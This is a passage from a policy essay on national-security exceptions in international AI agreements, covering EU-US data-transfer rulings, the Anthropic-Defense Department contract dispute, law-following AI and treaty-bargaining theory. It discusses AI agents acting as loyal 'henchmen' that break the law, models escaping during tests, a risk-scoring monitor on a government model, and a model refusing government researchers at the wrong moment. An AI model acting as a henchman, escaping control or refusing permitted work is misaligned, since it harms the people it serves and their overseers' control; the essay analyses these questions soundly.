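- bulk collection needs prior authorisation;
- the president can secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection.

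He cites *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* on the third ground. In that 2021 case, the European Court of Human Rights required bulk interception to be independently authorised at the outset.

American safeguards have become less secure since he filed. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by noyb, the group Schrems founded, argues that the ruling destroys the independent supervision that EU law requires. It adds that the review court is part of the Justice Department and that the president can change the order protecting its independence at any time. Advokatfirman Delphi's *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026) notes that Trump had also dismissed Democratic members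 of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the watchdogs that the General Court counted in the framework's favour.

The EU's data-protection authorities jointly asked the Commission on 31 July to examine the ruling's effect, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026). A Commission official, Louisa Klingvall, said in November that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access. Her answer is reasonable for the FTC but does not address the review court. On 19 November, Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) that Latombe's appeal was still pending and Schrems was preparing another challenge. The framework remained in force at the beginning of December, and more than 3,700 companies and other bodies were using it.

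### Why Washington moved

European governments had no power over American intelligence agencies, yet an American president changed those agencies' rules by executive order. The resulting framework is largely a copy of its predecessors, according to noyb, but the limits on bulk collection and the new complaints body were real concessions. Their timing is hard to explain without the court's 2020 judgment.

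The court had leverage because EU law prohibited the transfers by default. Once it struck down an arrangement, transfers under it lost their legal basis, and Brussels did not have to choose a sanction. There was no transition period, according to Alliancy's *EU-Etats-Unis*. Much of the burden fell on companies that Washington wanted to help. The Commission could not waive the judgment to improve relations, and a single citizen with a legal right could start the next case.

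AI negotiators have nothing comparable. No European has a legal right to learn that an American agency's model escaped during a test, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for security, so a court would have little to enforce. Europe also has less leverage than it had over data, which American companies wanted. Its hospitals and banks want American models, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut off the supply.

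Existing data rules cover part of the problem. If an American agency uses a frontier model to search Europeans' messages, the safeguards in Executive Order 14086 apply as they would with any other tool. The safeguards protect the people whose messages are searched, but they do not require anyone to test the model or tell an ally about a fault in it.

Allies could try to build similar leverage from the testing of commercial models. They might agree to accept one another's safety tests, so that an American developer could sell in twenty countries after one evaluation, and to suspend this recognition for any country whose agencies broke the agreed conditions. Developers would then have a reason to press their own government to comply. Suspension would hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, as the data rulings did. The scheme would work only if a large market such as the EU were willing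 to suspend recognition and accept slower access to new models.

### What the security services would say

Intelligence officials rarely argue in public about clauses in AI agreements, but their attitude to the Section 702 debate is a fair guide to their views. In November 2026 the attorney general, the director of the CIA and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wrote that Trump wanted the law extended now. Mother Jones reported that a renewal by the incoming Democratic Congress would probably bring stricter warrant rules. Clayton also runs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, so he would have a say in any American position on AI and intelligence.

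Their most practical objection is speed. If a model finds signs of an attack planned for tonight, a service can't wait for a judge to approve each further search. The OECD principles allow emergency exceptions if the law defines their justification, conditions and duration. A judge can also approve a whole programme of searches in advance. This is quicker, but the judge then knows less about what the model will do, so the inspector's later review has to be more thorough. Engineers can test the model itself months before an emergency, so the need for speed doesn't justify skipping those tests.

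The services would also say that every extra reader of a secret file is another possible leak. Closed courts and cleared inspectors keep the number of readers small, and the Section 702 court shows that a secret reviewer can find a serious fault. But the court authorised another year of collection despite its criticism, and the government missed the legal deadline of 13 September for publishing the ruling or a summary. Two senators had to demand publication, so an ally has little chance of seeing such a ruling. A conditional exception would therefore also need a rule on what governments tell their partners, such as how many times they have used the exception and which duties they suspended.

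The last objection is that conditions bind only those who accept them. China's intelligence services will not ask a commissioner for approval, and an American official could add that EU courts judge American surveillance while the EU treaties leave each member state responsible for its own national security. The second complaint is partly fair, but European services answer to the European Court of Human Rights, where Britain, America's closest intelligence partner, lost part of the *Big Brother Watch* case. On China, a necessity test still allows a service to do what it needs to do, with some added legal work, paperwork and delay. This burden is greatest for rules on surveillance, where a rival can move faster. It is much smaller for a rule that operators must be able to shut a model down, because a service gains no advantage over China by losing control of its own AI agent.

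## Writing limits into the models that governments buy

A conditional exception works only if a government enforces the conditions on its own security services. Some of the limits can instead come from the developer, which can train its model to refuse a task or sell the model on condition that nobody uses it for that task. The limit then applies to every customer, including intelligence agencies. In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department fought over two such limits, and the court papers show how much these limits can restrict a model's use once it is on a government network.

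### Where a limit can sit

A developer can limit how a model is used by training it to refuse certain requests, by adding technical safeguards around it, such as software that detects harmful requests and sometimes blocks them, or by prohibiting certain uses in its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes all three for Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, and for Claude Gov, the version that the defence department has used since March 2025.

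| Place | Who can change it | What Claude Gov had |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The developer, by training a new model, perhaps to a customer's order | Training tailored to national-security work |
| Technical safeguards | Whoever controls the software around the model | A monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but can't block it or show Anthropic the score |
| Terms of use | Both sides, by agreement | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare |

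Limits trained into a model are the hardest to change after delivery. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the department's systems. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. A trained limit therefore keeps working even when the developer can't see what the customer is doing.

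But training is also an imprecise way to set limits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A contract can let a government disease laboratory ask questions that other users may not, but a model often can't verify who is asking.

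Terms of use are precise but weak. Both disputed bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak. Yet the department spent months trying to remove the bans, which suggests that contract wording has some influence in a bureaucracy, where lawyers read it before a programme starts.

### Why an AI agent might obey an order that an official would refuse

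*Law-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most developed case for training limits into governments' AI agents. It starts by distinguishing loyalty from obedience to law. A loyal agent consistently follows its principal's instructions and acts for the principal's benefit. The article uses the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal.

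An AI agent that is loyal only to its principal will still obey most laws, because breaking them could get the principal into trouble. Human officials share this motive, but many also respect the law for its own sake, which an AI agent won't do unless someone designs it to. The motive to avoid trouble is weaker in government, because immunity doctrines often protect the state and its officials from being held to account afterwards.

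If a minister wanted a list of the journalists who have been talking to opposition politicians, an official might refuse, resign or tell a newspaper, but an AI agent built only for loyalty would compile it. A large abuse of power normally needs the cooperation of many officials, any of whom may refuse. Replacing them with a thousand copies of one model weakens this safeguard, because the copies will tend to behave alike. For the same reason, all of them would refuse if the model were designed well.

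The article proposes that designers give agents "a strong motivation to obey the law". Agents would find the relevant laws, keep up with changes to them and consult lawyers in hard cases, rather than follow a few statutes translated into computer code. Frontier models can already read laws in ordinary language. Legislators would impose duties directly on agents without granting them rights. In high-stakes fields such as government, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

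The proposal is more modest than it sounds, because it gives priority to core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and leaves open whether an agent may sometimes take a legal risk. The article is about future agents as capable as human experts, so its account of how henchmen would behave in a ministry is largely a prediction, based on reasoning about incentives rather than observation.

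Limits based on legality are hard to apply in practice because legality often depends on facts the agent can't check. Reading a citizen's messages may be lawful only with a warrant, and the agent has only the service's word that a warrant exists. But a service could hardly work with an agent that re-examined the legal basis for every step. A workable approach might have the agent ask for the claimed authority, record it, and refuse outright only the orders that no authority could make lawful.

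A law-following agent also does nothing about conduct that is harmful but legal. This weakness may make it more acceptable to Washington. The defence department demanded the use of Claude for every *lawful* purpose, and an agent that refuses only unlawful orders is, at least in principle, consistent with that demand.

### Whose law the agent should follow

An AI agent that works for a single country's agency can mostly follow that country's law. But allies fight and spy together, and their laws differ. Britain has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, and the United States has not. If both armies use one agent at a joint headquarters to plan an artillery strike, the agent could lawfully propose cluster shells to an American officer, but a British officer may not fire them.

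The agent could follow the law of whichever country gives the order. This rule is simple, and coalition armies already work this way, with each contingent keeping its own legal restrictions. But a service could avoid its own law by asking a partner with a looser one to make the request. Following the strictest ally's law would prevent this, but it would let one parliament decide how everyone else fights, and the American armed forces would not buy such an agent.

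Another possibility is to train models to refuse only what all the allies prohibit, such as torture, deliberate attacks on civilians, and helping a leader stay in power after losing an election. These limits are few, but they cover the orders that make an obedient model frightening. They can be trained in because they are the same for every customer. National rules on shells, warrants and data would go into the settings and contract for each deployment. Each government controls its own settings, so only the trained-in limits would hold against a government that wanted to remove them.

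### What Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was negotiating with Anthropic to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. It asked the company to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company dropped most of the remaining restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

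Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the two bans on different grounds. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Claude's maker may well know better than the customer how reliable the product is. But the surveillance argument is closer to a judgement that Congress has fallen behind, and a company has no special authority on that question.

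On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, extended its demand to all its AI contracts, ordering officials to add "any lawful use" wording. In his memo he also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move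 to another supplier.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth insisted on "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

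In its main risk memo, the department claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The government later backed away from this claim because the company has no access to deployed models. Its complaint about how exceptions would work was more reasonable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, recalled Anthropic saying that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. A commander facing incoming missiles would not want to depend on reaching a company by phone.

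### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2011 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
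| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

The California judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She also pointed to government behaviour that seemed inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. A day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cyber abilities.

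The judges in Washington were more deferential. In April they refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial management of military supplies "during an active military conflict", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. Their September ruling matters more for this debate because it treats trained behaviour as a possible security risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't alter the model afterwards.

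The evidence for that was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on the government's account that Anthropic had objected under its terms to a planned operation. The department feared that a refusal during combat could get people killed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. Still, an army can fairly worry about a model that refuses at the wrong moment, and anyone who wants trained limits has to show that this will rarely happen.

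The ruling also makes it riskier for other developers to keep their limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use FASCSA against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Seventeen former security officials from both parties' administrations told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" invites a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

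Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

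For now, the California judgment blocks the wider measures, but the FASCSA designation lets the defence department keep Anthropic out of its contracts. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other parts of the government can still buy from the company. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to American public-sector cyber teams on a government cloud. Each team must first pass Anthropic's verification programme, so the company still decides which officials may use its most sensitive model.

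### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If that is true, most of them accepted the lawful-use wording without objecting. But he was negotiating when he said this, and OpenAI describes its own contracts differently. In July 2026, OpenAI said its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

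On paper this is at least as strict as what Anthropic wanted, and it is hard to reconcile with a memo that requires "any lawful use" in every contract. Perhaps the contracts define the banned uses as things the law already forbids, or perhaps the department made an exception. That depends on what "mass" and "direct" mean in the contracts, and OpenAI's summary doesn't define them. In an internal message in February, Amodei used the phrase "safety theater" to dismiss the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department, but he wrote it hours after Anthropic lost the department as a customer.

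Both companies also publish documents on how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have needed in the past, which closely resembles the argument about henchmen. OpenAI's Model Spec has top-level rules that neither business customers nor users can override, and it lists mass surveillance among the harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate.

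These documents are a poor guide to the models a security service runs. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The CDC had trouble because it was using the ordinary Claude rather than the government version, so the two evidently differ in what they refuse. The defence department has also begun using frontier models tuned for military work. An ally that reads a published document learns how the public version should behave, but would have to ask separately about the agency's version.

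### Who should set the limits

The main objection to these limits is democratic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that the president and the defence department command the armed forces, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk). Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company's terms can also change with its owners, and people who like Anthropic's two bans might dislike another company's. For example, a firm could refuse to let its model help defend an ally that its investors had fallen out with.

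OpenAI largely agrees. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules.

A modest reply is that a seller may decline to sell. The government can then drop the supplier under ordinary procurement law, as Lawfare points out, and the California judge agreed that the department was free to choose its vendors. This arrangement works well when several models are about equally good. If one company were far ahead, as Anthropic may briefly have been with Mythos, its refusal would come closer to the veto Hegseth complained about.

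One company's limits also achieve little because agencies can easily switch suppliers. The department gave itself about six months to replace Anthropic. A limit that applies to one supplier changes which model an agency uses, but may not change what the agency uses it for.

Allied governments could solve both problems by adopting the limits jointly. Elected leaders would then choose the limits, preferably with their parliaments' approval, and an agency could not escape them by switching to another supplier in an allied country. OpenAI wants democracies to develop "compatible safety frameworks", though it was discussing frontier risks in general and did not propose limits on armies. The White House Accord is no substitute because it doesn't limit government use.

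Joint adoption is weakened by the fact that the government most opposed to such limits hosts most of the developers. Suppose Britain, France and Norway required a trained limit and the United States did not. An American developer that trained the limit into every copy could lose its defence contracts under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. It would therefore probably make two versions, and the allies would have limited only the one they buy. Governments could also repeal a joint limit as easily as they adopted it, but their partners would know, whereas an agency and a supplier can amend a secret contract without anyone noticing.

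A limit on surveillance would be harder to agree on than a limit based on reliability. A reliability limit, such as a ban on letting a model choose targets until it passes certain tests, can lapse when the models improve, and a general might accept it to protect nearby troops. A surveillance limit is permanent and restricts something that agencies want to do. It would be better to negotiate the two separately.

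### When an ally buys from a foreign developer

On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for battlefield analysis made by the American company Palantir. The American armed forces and NATO's operational command also use it. Poland's defence minister said the servers and data would stay with the Polish forces, who would "hold all the tools and all the keys in our hands". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir, argues that this arrangement settles where the data is kept but not who writes and updates the software. A joint rule on limits would have to deal with the same problem for frontier models.

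An agreement on such limits would first have to say whom they protect. Anthropic's surveillance ban covered Americans. If Poland bought a model on those terms, its intelligence service could not use it for mass surveillance of people in Chicago but could use it on people in Kraków. Rewriting the ban to cover "the buyer's own residents" would protect people in Kraków from Polish agencies but not from American ones. A ban covering everyone in the signatory states would protect people in both cities, but it is by far the least likely to be signed because it would restrict the foreign intelligence collection that American and European agencies do now.

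The rule would also need to require developers to tell the buyer about trained limits, including any their home government had asked for. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a developer's training could constrain the American armed forces, which deal with an American company under American law. Poland has more reason to worry, because an American agency might ask for an export version that refuses to help with operations Washington dislikes, and a Polish officer could discover this during such an operation. Poland should be able to test each version before using it, as the American department already does with Claude.

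Buyers also face the risk of withdrawal, since the developer's government can intervene overnight, as the June order on Anthropic's models showed. A model on Poland's own servers would keep running, because a developer without access can't switch it off, but Poland would get no repaired versions. A model that Poland reached through an American cloud service could stop working. Poland would want a notice period and continued repairs for dangerous faults. Washington would want to keep the power to cut off a buyer that broke the shared limits, and might reasonably insist on it.

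The natural choice to handle exceptions is an independent Polish body that applies the tests of a conditional exception. If a Polish general or his minister could waive a shared limit alone, the service could switch it off, and Poland would not accept having to ask a company in San Francisco. The body could also receive the kind of risk scores that Claude Gov records and Anthropic never sees, so that a Polish reviewer would learn of a suspicious request without an American company reading Polish secrets.

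Finally, the rule would have to cover models that a state builds or retrains for itself. Otherwise the limits would apply to Poland, which has to buy its models, but not to any signatory that can train its own.

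## Does an exception bring in more states than it costs in coverage?

Joint limits on frontier models would achieve little without the United States, which hosts most of the developers. The usual argument for a national-security exception is that it would persuade the United States to join, so the agreement would lose some coverage of military and intelligence work but cover much more commercial work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each government would do without the exception, which is hard for outsiders to know. Political scientists have studied the same problem in trade, pollution and arms control for decades.

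### Why a full list of signatories can mislead

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give the example of school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals does any harm, so she counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The counts are about the same, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments choose treaties in much the same way, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

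Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Many treaties with good compliance are shallow. For example, the interim agreement from the first round of Soviet-American arms talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let both sides add missiles on submarines. An AI agreement with a blanket national-security exclusion could likewise have perfect compliance among armies because it would require nothing of them. Its civilian provisions could be shallow too if developers already run the required tests.

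Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In the researchers' model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and as the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A cut of 5% holds if a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation for two periods. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A rule on intelligence agencies would be deep in this sense, and allies have few ways to punish Washington for ignoring it.

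Downs and colleagues would respond to this by strengthening enforcement, or by restricting membership to states that will seldom need to defect, though it could also be an argument for leaving the agencies out. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) develops the second idea into a strategy of admitting members in sequence, according to their preferences. For frontier AI, this might mean that Norway, Canada and a few others agree on strict rules first and the United States joins later, if at all. In 1996, Downs and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether states have to choose between a deep agreement and a large one.

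### A worked example

Suppose three states, A, B and C, carry out 100 units of risky frontier AI activity between them. A quarter of each state's activity is security work and the rest is civil. All the numbers are invented.

| State | Civil units | Security units | Value to the state of each unit covered anywhere | Cost of covering its civil work | Cost of covering its security work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
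| A | 52.5 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each state benefits from coverage anywhere, because an AI agent that escapes in one country can do damage in another. State A benefits less from each unit of coverage, perhaps because its government thinks it can deal with accidents by itself.

A would stay out of an agreement that has no exception. If A joined, the agreement would cover all 100 units, and A would gain 50 from that coverage but lose 50 by joining, for a net gain of zero. If A stays out, B and C still cover their own 30 units, so A gains 15 without losing anything.

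With a blanket exclusion for security work, A gives up only 10 by joining. The agreement covers 75 units, so A ends up with 37.5 minus 10, or 27.5. If it stayed out, it would get 11.25 from the civil work of B and C, so it joins, and the others do too.

The third option is a conditional exception, under which an independent review keeps half of each state's security work inside the agreement. This costs the three states 12, 3 and 1.2 on top of their civil costs, but all three still do better by joining.

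| | No exception | Blanket exclusion | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | B and C | All three | All three |
| Units covered | 30 | 75 | 87.5 |
| Net benefit to A | 15 | 27.5 | 21.75 |
| Net benefit to B | 16 | 71 | 80.5 |
| Net benefit to C | 24 | 73 | 84.3 |

On these numbers, an exception is clearly worth having. Full scope is the strictest option on paper but covers the least, because A, which has most of the activity, would not join. The three states disagree only about which exception to write. A prefers the exclusion and the other two prefer the review, but all three would accept either one rather than have A stay out.

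### How far to trust the numbers

A might relabel civil work as security work. An agreement with the exclusion would cover less than a full-scope one only if relabelling removed more than 45 units. For that to happen, A would have to relabel more than about 86% of its civil work, or all three states would have to relabel more than 60% of theirs. Less relabelling would still reduce coverage, which would fall from 75 units to 54 if A relabelled 40% of its civil work.

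The example also treats every unit as equally dangerous. B and C might think security work is more dangerous, since it may include agents built to break into networks. But covering their own security work would protect them better than covering A's civil work only if they thought security work was more than seven times as dangerous per unit. If A agreed that it was even three times as dangerous, A would join without any exception.

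The result depends much more on the burden of 40 that A would bear by covering its security work. If A joins with no exception, it adds 70 units of coverage, which it values at 35. After subtracting the civil burden of 10, it would accept a security burden of up to 25. If the true burden is 24 and A's negotiators claim 40, the allies will grant an exclusion that A didn't need and lose 25 units of coverage. A has a strong incentive to exaggerate, and B and C can't easily check a claim about secret work.

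The allies could also make the opposite mistake. If A's cost for civil work were above 26.25, A would stay out even with a blanket exclusion, and B and C would have narrowed their own agreement from 30 units to 22.5 to attract a state that would not join either way. The Trump administration's refusal of a joint G7 statement seems closer to this case than to any in the table, because none of the administration's stated objections concerned secrets.

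B would want the exclusion even if A did not exist. Without A, B gets 18.5 from an agreement that covers only civil work and 16 from one that covers everything. B may still find it convenient to say that the exclusion is for A's sake. EU governments insisted on excluding national security from their own AI Act, where no American vote was at stake, so at least some of them seem to be in B's position.

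### Different duties for different members

In the example, all members accept the same terms. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) shows that if members have to adopt one identical policy, each reluctant state that joins pulls the policy towards its own preference, so the agreement gets shallower as it grows. But if members can accept different levels of duty, a reluctant state can do less without making the others do less. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different limits on greenhouse gases for different countries.

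If only A gets the exclusion, and B and C accept the review for their own security work, the agreement covers 78.75 units. That is less than if all three accepted the review but more than if all three had the exclusion. Each state also does better than if all three had the exclusion, with about 29.4 for A, 71.8 for B and 75.6 for C. B and C each gain from the other's review, though B would not accept the review if it were the only state reviewed.

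Safety rules for AI systems seem well suited to this arrangement. Norway can test its AI agents more thoroughly than the United States does. The difficulty is political, since a British minister would have to explain to Parliament why MI6 needs an inspector when the CIA doesn't. An unequal agreement might also cause trouble later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, argues that a conflict between breadth and depth could emerge as an organisation admits more members, even if there was none at the start. The study looks at trade partly because the trade system's members decide by consensus. If an AI agreement also required consensus, a member with few duties of its own could block new duties for the rest.

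Gilligan also distinguishes benefits that members can keep to themselves from benefits that reach everyone. A's free 15 in the example is of the second kind, because fewer accidents in B and C help A whether or not it joins. Members could keep other benefits of an AI agreement to themselves by sharing test results and incident warnings only with one another, which would make staying out less attractive. If A got no benefit while outside, it would be indifferent between staying out and joining with no exception. But allies would be reluctant to hide a dangerous fault from the country whose companies are best placed to fix it.

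### An exception with a price

The strongest theoretical support for exceptions comes from research on trade agreements. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) study escape clauses, which let a country suspend its commitments without breaking or leaving the agreement. They assume that a government can't predict the pressure it will face at home. A sudden rise in imports, for example, might threaten an important industry just before an election. Without an escape clause, the government would have to ignore the industry or break the agreement and risk retaliation. With one, it can protect the industry for a while, accept a penalty and then resume its commitments.

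The penalty for using an exception matters as much as the permission to use it. If the penalty is too light, governments use the exception all the time and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too heavy, a government under severe pressure leaves altogether. Under the main world trade agreement, a country that used the standard escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner note that industries could avoid this by accusing foreign firms of dumping, meaning selling at unfairly low prices, because that complaint was usually less burdensome. An exception that is easy to use can therefore undermine a stricter one in the same agreement.

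A blanket exclusion for national security puts no burden on the state that uses it and never expires, so this theory gives it little support. The theory gives much stronger support to an escape clause for emergencies. If war broke out and an army wanted to use a new model to find incoming drones before the agreed tests were complete, an escape clause would let it go ahead, perhaps on condition that the government notifies its partners, finishes the tests within six months and has a minister personally renew the exemption if the war continues. These conditions would be deliberately burdensome. An intelligence agency that routinely runs the same kind of agent in peacetime has no such emergency, and its government can budget for the tests.

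Trade officials can measure a tariff and its penalty in money. A skipped safety test is harder to price, and partners can't claim compensation if they never hear about it. Even so, Rosendorff and Milner's other argument applies fairly well to AI agreements. Escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude because a government that fears the terms will turn out badly knows it can get temporary relief. That fear is reasonable here, since nobody can say what armed forces will need from frontier AI in five years.

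### Who can afford to wait

In the example, the review covers more than the exclusion does, and two of the three states prefer it, but they may still not get it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states have to settle which agreement to make before enforcement becomes an issue. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more they stand to gain by holding out for better terms.

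These estimates treat the numbers in the table as annual and assume that B and C keep a full-scope agreement between themselves during the talks. If A refuses the review and the others give in a year later, A loses 6.75 during that year and gains 5.75 in every year afterwards, so it gains overall if the agreement then lasts at least two years. If B refuses the exclusion and A gives in a year later, B loses 55 during that year and gains 9.5 in every year afterwards, so it needs about six years to recover its loss. B is therefore likely to give in first, even though it has the better proposal.

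States can sometimes pressure a partner by threatening to go ahead without it. Fearon cites the 1980s talks on Europe's single market, when France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free-trade area whenever bargaining with Britain stalled. He adds that this works against states that are not essential to the agreement, so it would probably have worked on C. But A is essential because it has 70 of the 100 units, and it would mind staying out much less than the others would mind its absence.

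Fearon also disagrees with Downs and colleagues about the Cold War. If poor enforcement had kept arms control shallow, he argues, leaders should have been unhappy about it and trying to improve it. But in the 1950s, senior American officials were content to wait. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, believed that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it shouldn't give up for little in return. Some American officials may now see their lead in frontier AI in a similar way, and an exception for secrets would not change their minds.

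Governments also have to bargain at home. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes negotiation as a game that leaders play on two levels at once, because a deal abroad needs formal or informal approval at home. For an American president, a treaty needs formal approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Informal approval may mean that the heads of the armed forces don't publicly oppose it. An exception can make a deal acceptable to these military leaders.

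Putnam's main example suggests that allies can look for support inside each other's governments as well as make concessions. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany agreed to spend more, Japan promised faster growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. The deal worked because each government already contained a powerful minority that wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. American officials sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Allies who want a narrower exception for AI would benefit from finding out whether anyone in the Pentagon or the American testing agency privately wants it too.

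### The landmine ban

In September 1997 about a hundred governments met in Oslo to finish a treaty against anti-personnel mines. The draft banned producing, stockpiling, transferring and using them, with no exceptions. The United States wanted to keep using mines to defend South Korea. *World Corners US on Land Mine Pact*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cited official estimates that a North Korean invasion would kill 6,000 more American and South Korean troops if the mines were gone. Before the talks, the Arms Control Association reported that many supporters of the ban thought an exemption for Korea would violate the spirit of the treaty.

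American negotiators first asked for an explicit Korean exception and supported a nine-year delay after ratification so that the Pentagon could develop alternatives. The Spokesman-Review pointed out that the treaty already had a ten-year phase-out, so the United States might not have had to comply for nineteen years. Over the last weekend the Americans softened their position. The Independent reported that their new proposal would let any country delay the ban on laying new mines for nine years from signature, whereas negotiators had been discussing two. The Mail & Guardian reported that the Americans also demanded an exemption for "smart" anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines.

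Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister, called Bill Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. Campaigners and the governments most committed to the ban denounced the idea, according to the Acronym Institute. On 16 September the American delegation asked for another 24 hours to find support. It found none, RFE/RL (1997) reported the next day, and the conference approved the draft. Clinton then announced that he would not sign, saying he would not send soldiers to defend freedom without making them "as secure as possible" (Garamone, *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*, Defense Department, 1997).

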